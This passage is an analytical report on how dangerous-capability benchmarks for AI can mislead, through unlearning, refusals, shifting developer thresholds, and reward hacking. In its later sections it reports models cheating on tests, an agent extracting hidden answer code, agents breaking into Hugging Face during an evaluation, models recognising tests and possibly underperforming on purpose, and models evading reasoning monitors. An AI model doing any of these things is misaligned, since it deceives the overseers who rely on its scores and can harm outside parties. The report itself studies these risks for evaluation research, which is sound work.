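O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made roughly this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. To build the filter, they used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their stricter version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the milder version passed flagged documents to a second model for review and so removed only 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

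The filtered models had little of the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the knowledge throughout. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that people could consistently undo earlier defences within a few hundred steps. Suppressed knowledge therefore seems to return far faster than a model can first learn it, so much of what returns after unlearning was probably never removed.

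The lower danger score after filtering therefore reflects a real change in the model. But the model can still use hazardous information it is given, for example through a search tool. A filtered model could score near chance on WMDP without tools and do much better once it can look things up. Someone deciding whether to release a product with web search would want to test it with web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, helped with this problem, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

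The experiment also tested only models that are weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The filter targeted only biology, and its list of terms came from the same project as the test. A low WMDP score is therefore better evidence that the filter removed WMDP's topics than that it removed every dangerous topic. Filtering also can't help with models that are already trained.

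### Scores that fall because the model refuses

Refusals can greatly distort a danger score, as SecureBio found when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with especially worrying viruses, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% and scored 64.7%.

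If testers mark refusals as wrong, Opus 4 can't score above 10% on this test and appears far less capable than GPT-5.5. SecureBio therefore uses refusal-corrected scoring, which counts only the questions a model answers. On that measure, both Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.5.

The correction assumes that a model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may be wrong. Perhaps it refuses the most dangerous questions, and these are also the hardest. Suppose a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and gets a fraction a of the others right. Its score without any refusals would then lie somewhere in the range

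$$(1-r)\,a \;\le\; \text{score} \;\le\; (1-r)\,a + r$$

If a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from about 46% to 81%, which is still informative. If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%, and the corrected score of 70% is little more than a guess. It would be better to test a version of the model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse.

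Counting every refusal as a failure can also understate how much help a model gives. The pre-release GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of attempts at one of SecureBio's biology programming tasks, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. In a protein-design test, the model sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then provided much of what the original task required. It earned marks on one part of that test even though every attempt contained a refusal.

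A score with safeguards in place measures what a user can get from the product as sold. A capability score measures what the model could do if the safeguards failed, which matters if someone finds a jailbreak, steals the weights or downloads them legally. Both are worth publishing, but a single number can't measure both. For example, a score of 10% with safeguards in place could come from a model that knows very little or from an expert model that nearly always refuses, and only the expert model becomes dangerous when its safeguards fail.

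A refusal is visible in the transcript, but developers can also train a model to underperform on hazard tests while performing normally on everything else. The model would then have a low WMDP score and an intact MMLU score, as it would after successful unlearning, so these two scores alone can't rule out such training.

### Who the suppression stops

Suppression can still be well worth having, even though a skilled attacker would defeat it. Most people who might misuse a model can't retrain one, and many would give up after a few refusals. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's habit of withholding practical details probably limits how much it helps novices, though its high-level advice could still help experienced people. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model and suppression stops 90 of them. The danger falls by 90% if all 100 are equally capable, and by less if the remaining ten are the most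 skilled.

The argument is strongest for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Users there can't retrain the model or remove the stored activations that Turani and colleagues rely on, and the developer can watch for people who keep trying. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because only one skilled person has to restore the knowledge and share the result for the other 99 people to use it without any skill.

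The defence also requires that ordinary users can't get around the suppression by accident. NPO fails here in Pan and Wang's experiment, since anyone can ask the model to reconsider. RMU passes, so it might still reduce casual misuse even if retraining can undo it. A developer who wants credit for a lower WMDP score should therefore report how much effort it takes to raise the score again, which can range from a request to reconsider to retraining the model.

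## What developers did when scores were high

A developer can respond to a high danger score without lowering it. Between May 2025 and autumn 2026, AI companies added safeguards, limited who got their models, switched to other tests, turned to expert judgement, rewrote rules that referred to the scores, and advertised the results.

### Precautions before proof

Anthropic groups its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Its policy requires a higher level when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when Anthropic hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic may therefore have to add protections because of an unclear test result.

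Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed this level. It applied the protections anyway because its policy allows it to err on the side of caution, and because starting early gave it time to refine them before they became necessary. It kept the option of removing them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2.

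The new protections were narrow. Separate models called classifiers monitor users' questions and Opus 4's answers, and block certain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably extract long chains of weapons-related help. It didn't try to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the formula for sarin.

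More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, giving staff time to notice.

These protections use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so a developer deciding whether to add them has some reason to hope for a low score.

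xAI also added safeguards after high biology scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test when developers connected to it directly, and 71% in xAI's consumer product. Human experts scored 22%. xAI responded by adding filters to all its products to block detailed help with particular steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. It added none for hacking, because its models were still much weaker than human professionals at complete attacks.

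The filters did not catch everything. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that a newer filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the requests included text designed to trick the system. The model may still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these are not rates of harmful answers.

OpenAI's own levels are called High and Critical. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer by itself, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in hacking. It described both decisions as precautions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the Critical level in hacking, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

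### New tests and new reasons

xAI's case for why its models' hacking ability was acceptable changed as that ability grew. In August 2025, when Grok 4 solved 43% of Cybench's challenges, xAI's reason was that its models were weaker than human professionals. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a score of 53%. This time xAI argued that the model didn't exceed the current frontier, so it probably didn't add much risk.

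By June, xAI (2026) had concluded that frontier models could already give meaningful help with finding targets, writing exploits and running attacks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, gives another reason, which is that the model improved on its predecessor mostly in defence.

Each of these claims may have been true when xAI made it. But neither a comparison with rival models nor the share of gains that went to defence measures what an attacker's model can do, which is what matters to someone whose computers are under attack.

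xAI also changed its tests. The Grok 4.6 card has no Cybench score. Its main hacking tests are CyberGym, where a model reproduces crashes and builds exploits for known flaws, and CVE-Bench, where it attacks flaws in web applications. xAI's policy is to replace benchmarks when it finds better ones, which is reasonable, since old tests saturate. But outsiders can't tell how much hacking ability improved between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 unless one of the models has scores on both the old and new tests, which xAI could have provided by running Cybench on Grok 4.6.

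The same model can get different scores on tests with the same name. xAI reported a virology score of 60% for Grok 4 in its 2025 model cards and 55% in its April 2026 card. The earlier cards left out questions with images, and the later one probably included them. If a company had set a threshold at 58%, whether Grok 4 crossed it would have depended on the choice of questions.

### xAI's numerical limit

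In August 2025, xAI adopted an unusually precise release rule in its Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025). The company would deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 1 in 2 and it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI used the MASK score like that of a danger benchmark, although MASK isn't strictly one because it measures a tendency rather than a capability.

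MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation where lying would benefit it and record its answer. They then ask it separately what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

The figures below come from xAI's own model cards, except those for two models. The rate for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the rates for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

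| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
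| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI exceeded its limit almost immediately. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework, and the model's rate was well above 50%. One could argue that lying under pressure matters less in a programming tool than in a general assistant. But the rule applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for programming tools. Grok 4 Fast met the limit only when it reasoned before answering. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model could also skip reasoning entirely, and in that mode its rate was 63%.

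Grok 4.1 met the limit, but so narrowly that chance could explain it. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 49% rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 1.6\%$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 52%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about a quarter of the time. A release rule with a safety margin would have required a rate of about 47% or less.

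The limit probably had little influence on how xAI built its models, although several scores just below 50% might suggest that the company was aiming for it. The rate rose from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, and a company determined to look compliant would be unlikely to have released a model at 71.9%. The limit was also easy for Grok 4 to meet. The framework and Grok 4's model card have the same date, so xAI may have known about Grok 4's 43% when it chose the limit.

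xAI did try to make its models more honest. It told Grok 4 to be honest in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. It also trained Grok 4.1 for honesty, and penalised Grok 4.20 during training for harmful tendencies such as deception. xAI found that the instruction and the training each lowered the dishonesty rate. An instruction is a real safeguard for as long as it stays in place, but it may do little once someone removes it.

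The fall to 27% for Grok 4.20 is harder to interpret because the two numbers may come from different versions of MASK. The card compares it with Grok 4's 43%, the same figure that xAI had published for the original test. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better. But following instructions better also made it more willing to obey system prompts that encouraged misuse. In xAI's audit of tasks with such prompts, its rate of harmful cooperation was 32%, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The same change may therefore have improved the MASK score, which xAI had a limit for, while worsening the rate of harmful cooperation, which had no limit.

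The next version of the test, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, because an actor who claims to be a king isn't lying, but it means nobody can compare Grok 4.6's 1.90% with the 50% limit or with the earlier scores. xAI could have shown how much of the drop came from the new marking by scoring one model's answers under both the old and new rules.

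The limit was still in place in December 2025, when xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The version of 30 June 2026 no longer includes it. That version still mentions thresholds but gives no numbers for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI gave no specific reason for dropping the numbers, saying only that it may change its approach as it learns more. The new text uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so European rules may have prompted the rewrite. xAI probably didn't drop the limit to let a failing model through, because Grok 4.20 had already scored far below it.

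The LessWrong post argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If so, abandoning the limit did little harm to safety. But even a poor limit lets outsiders see when a company breaks its own rule, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1. They can't do that with the new framework. According to the Grok 4.6 card, the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. It scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the score of human experts. xAI may have good reasons for setting the threshold above that score, but readers would need to see the threshold to judge.

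### From tests to judgement on AI research

Anthropic also moved from test scores to judgement to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research. The worry is that models could help build better models so quickly that safety work can't keep up. Anthropic has a capability threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this research. Once its models scored near the maximum on its tests of research tasks, Anthropic could no longer use those tests to tell how close the models were to the threshold.

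One substitute was to ask staff how much faster they worked with AI, but people can badly misjudge this. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. METR later estimated that the tools had come to speed developers up by about 20%. So a survey in which researchers report working twice as fast is weak evidence by itself, although they may well be right that the tools have improved.

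A second substitute was outside review. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways anticipated in the review. An outside reviewer can therefore correct a company's judgement, at least when the company cooperates.

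METR's investigation in autumn 2026 was much more thorough. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, the material METR could examine included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

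Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's capability index, which covers easily checked tasks, was growing faster. thezvi notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders couldn't have found this from public models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling.

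METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but not all. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.4 times the old one, and AI would raise it from 1.4 to 2, a further factor of about 1.4. Whether that counts as dramatic depends on whether the threshold applies to the total speedup or only to AI's part.

Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the models already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Her view is worth taking seriously because she works at METR and could read the full report, but it is not an official judgment by Anthropic. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. It considered this finding tentative because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more data.

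Hardly anyone else can check these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Under their agreement, METR could disclose only how much access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, because details of its methods could help competitors build stronger models. Still, anyone can run WMDP on an open model and dispute the result, while here the public has to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

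METR's investigation was still more useful than another saturated test would have been. A benchmark can show that a model completes research tasks, but not whether a company that uses the model makes faster progress.

### When a high score sells

Companies also want high scores on some of the abilities that make a model dangerous. For example, customers pay for programming skill, which hackers also need. xAI acknowledges that models with advanced coding skills and no safeguards are also better at attacking and defending computers.

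The Grok 4.6 card shows what happened to seven scores when xAI trained a better programming model:

| Test | What it measures | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 54.0% | 65.9% |
| FrontierCode | Code that maintainers would accept | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Command-line tasks | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| SecureCodeReview | Fixing security flaws | 49.4% | 58.7% |
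| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| CyberGym | Exploiting known flaws | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge useful for hacking | 83.2% | 90.1% |

All seven scores rose. xAI lists office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and writing faster code for AI chips among the subjects of its reinforcement learning, but not hacking. The results fit the idea that commercial training can raise danger scores without anyone intending it, but they don't prove it, because the two models differ in many ways. The DeepSWE programming score rose by 12 points while the CyberGym hacking score barely rose, so better programming doesn't translate directly into better hacking.

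If a developer trained a model directly on a danger benchmark, the score could rise much more than the ability. xAI's model cards contain no direct evidence that it did this. For MASK, they describe training a model to be honest, which isn't the same as training it on MASK's questions. But the cards describe training only briefly, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that xAI didn't train on the benchmarks. A model could also learn test questions by accident. WMDP's questions are public, and xAI trains its models on public internet data. It reports filtering the data for quality and safety, but doesn't mention removing test questions.

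xAI presents its hacking and biology scores differently. The Grok 4.6 card ranks the model against competitors on CyberGym, in the same kind of chart as its programming results, and describes its hacking skills as most useful to defenders. On the virology test and WMDP, it compares the model only with Grok 4.5. The likely reason is commercial, since plenty of customers want a model that finds security flaws, while few would choose one for its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

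METR's time horizon has become the best-known danger score that companies want to raise, though its validity is disputed. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and investors follow METR's chart closely. This is a journalist's description of a rivalry, and it doesn't show that either company trained on METR's tasks. The newspaper also reports that METR accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money.

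If companies train models on tasks like METR's, the models may get better at long programming jobs in general, and their higher horizons would reflect a real improvement. The horizons would be misleading if the models improved only on METR's particular tasks, which METR can check by testing them on new ones. Most horizons changed little in METR's January 2026 revision, which is mildly reassuring, although the enlarged task set presumably keeps many of the old tasks.

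An inflated danger score is usually less harmful than one that is too low, because it leads to unnecessary precautions rather than a lack of necessary ones. But people could learn to dismiss high scores as marketing. A company that advertises its model's hacking ability may still want the score to stay below the level at which its own rules require expensive safeguards.

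## When the tested model pursues the score

The tested model can also make its own score meaningless. A model that works for hours with tools has many chances to find the answers or interfere with the program that grades its work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task.

### How training can teach a model to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model's reward depends only on the score it gets. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts dates, and a computer checks the program on ten examples. If the model writes the ten expected answers into the program, it gets the same reward as if it had solved the problem. Training then makes the model more likely to do this again.

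Cheating has the biggest advantage on tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a model works honestly in 99% of its attempts at a hard task and succeeds in 5% of those. In the other 1% it takes a shortcut, which works 90% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, then q, the share of attempts that use the shortcut, changes from one round to the next as follows:

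$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}} = \frac{0.90}{0.05}\times\frac{q_n}{1-q_n}$$

The share rises from 1% to 15% after one round, 77% after two and 98% after three. If honest work also succeeded 90% of the time, the share would stay at 1%. Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers can penalise cheating when they detect it. But these penalties also favour any cheating the developer fails to detect.

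Atinafu and Cohen (2026) describe this weakness in tests where an AI agent builds a machine-learning system and is scored with a single number. The agent can raise its score by changing how the score is calculated or by looking at data reserved for the final test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks with less blatant shortcuts, where they could skip a verification step or infer the answer from information stored near the task. Testers who don't look for such shortcuts will mistake them for ability.

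### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR was looking for cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it still couldn't get a usable time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

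METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, so the estimate depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 4-hour tasks and eight at 16-hour tasks. On the 4-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly seven times. On the 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. The table shows the time horizons METR's curve would give for this invented example, next to METR's real estimates with their 95% intervals.

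| Runs with cheating | Success on 16-hour tasks (example) | Horizon (example) | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 of 8 | 9.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 2 of 4 | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 6 of 8 | 97 hours | over 270 hours |

In the example's last row, the model does almost as well on the long tasks as on the short ones, so the curve falls slowly and reaches 50% only at 97 hours, six times the length of the longest task. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, as Lee explains, and counting cheating as success removes many of those failures. METR also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

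METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. This can also be too generous, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It also makes the model look better than it is if the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The third number gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and it is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its estimates unreliable.

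The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Errors in the human completion times matter much less. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should help set an upper limit, but METR still has to decide how to score cheating on them.

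How to score cheating depends on what the time horizon is used for. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a day's programming should count cheating as failure. For someone worried about hacking, cheating is a bad sign, because an attacker also needs to find hidden files and get around restrictions. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can lower a model's score for behaviour that ought to increase concern.

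METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, and that it was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was probably the best evidence available, but cheating could have affected those scores too. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

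### A real breach during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. They judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks.

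This fits the earlier calculation, since fooling the scorer is the only way to pass an impossible task. But it doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

An impossible task can't measure hacking ability, because a correct scorer would give every agent zero. A careful tester would then throw the result out. Yet these agents showed that they could break into a real company. Anyone who saw only the scores would have missed the evaluation's clearest evidence of danger.

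The evaluation also led to the harm. Testers who want to rule out danger have good reasons to give a model a large computing budget, powerful tools and difficult targets, but these choices also make an accident more serious. Better isolation reduces this risk, though Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, doubts that isolation can eliminate it. He told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that it is hard to build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you".

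A test just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is in training. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, who expects a capable, misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal tests.

### When a model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. This matters because testers usually assume that a model treats a test like ordinary use. The benchmark uses transcripts of evaluations from developers' system cards and transcripts from ordinary use. It measures how reliably a model recognises the evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. The ordinary transcripts are necessary because a model that called everything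 a test would otherwise get a perfect score.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, and finds that less advanced models can show evaluation awareness too. It warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds", meaning that a model may behave worse in use than it did on the test. But a model that notices a test may not behave differently because of it, so a safety claim should specify whether the testers measured awareness or a change in behavior.

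If a model recognises that it is being tested, its danger score can be too low or too high. The score will be too low if the model deliberately underperforms or behaves better than it otherwise would. It can be too high if the model recognises a capture-the-flag challenge and infers that someone has planted a weakness for it to find, a clue it wouldn't have when attacking a real company. The model might also assume the target is fake and attempt an attack it would otherwise refuse.

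Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 2.8%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5%. Cheating seems to have roughly halved, although the model cheats as often as before in ordinary use.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported finding more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes this from the system card and adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it. Counting visible signs misses awareness that a model doesn't show, so it is hard to say how much awareness itself has increased.

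GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse than before on some biology tests. thezvi worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose, but a small drop could just as easily be due to chance. OpenAI still applied its High level for biology, so the drop didn't loosen the precautions. If safeguards depended on the score alone, the cause of a small drop could determine whether a dangerous model got weaker ones.

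### How often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the most useful current comparison of cheating rates, because it puts models from different developers through the same test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, runs agents through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheats and averages this across the scenarios. The tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. This cheating benchmark covers 20 models, including these four from November 2026:

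| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |

The highest rate is 23 times the lowest, so advanced models don't inevitably cheat this often. But we can't conclude that OpenAI fixed the problem METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's suite includes tasks that would take a person a day or more, which give a model more incentive to cheat than ordinary tasks do. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

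An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Small rates also add up when people use a model heavily. At 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is 55%. The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a skipped check and a break-in at another company would each count as one case.

These are also only the cases that testers detect. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cheating in programming tasks, and extra hidden tests added little. Unclear cases are harder to spot, and some models may be getting better at hiding what they do. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

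METR doesn't treat a low rate of misbehaviour as simply good news. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour, so OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more that they had learned to avoid detection. This argument could make any result look bad, whether the rate is high or low. Resolving this requires checking how well the detection works, and METR says this takes deep access to a developer's internal systems.

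### Evidence that depends on the developer

So far, outsiders have had that kind of access only when a developer agreed. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

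The Hugging Face investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They inferred why the agents attacked largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Neither the breach nor the fact that it happened during a test is in doubt.

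Evaluators also have reason to be tactful with developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side", and some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model.

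Two well-documented incidents, both at OpenAI, show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that lets investigators in can look worse than one that keeps its incidents secret.

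## What reviews of benchmarks find, and the alternatives to one score

The evidence so far comes from a few well-known tests. Three reviews have looked for similar weaknesses across hundreds of benchmarks, although many of these do not measure dangerous capabilities.

### What the reviews counted

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies 210 safety benchmarks, which cover harms such as biased answers, toxic language and help with dangerous requests. By its count, 170 (81%) test only for risks that people already understand, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new versions of known problems, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A model that was dangerous in an unexpected way could therefore do well on almost all of these benchmarks.

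Of the benchmarks, 166 (79%) also rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't show how bad a failure is. If one model insults two users in a hundred and another tells two in a hundred how to grow a dangerous virus, both fail 2% of the time. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

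Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. A pass-or-fail score is less of a problem in a capability test, because whether a model captured the flag on Cybench is a fact, and people can judge severity afterwards. A bigger problem for danger benchmarks may be that 143 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed use only a single exchange with the model. In Pan and Wang's experiment, some models that had undergone unlearning recovered much of their lost score when the researchers just asked them to reconsider.

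In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks, focusing on construct validity. Ulurmak and Kurban report that the review found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. If one model scores 50% on a 100-question virology test and another scores 55%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so either model could be the more capable one, but a regulator with a limit of 52% would treat them differently.

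The third review asks how long benchmarks stay useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 text benchmarks. Their saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. It was 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

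That figure of nearly half depends a good deal on the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a 1,000-question test where the top models score about 90%, a gap of 4.5 points between first and fifth then counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the gap would have to be under 1 point to count as high. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index can also be high when the top models all score about equally badly.

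Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. This is encouraging for danger benchmarks, which usually need expert authors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will avoid saturation. Academics and consultants wrote WMDP's questions, and OpenAI's o1 already scored about 87% on them.

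### Weighting failures by exposure

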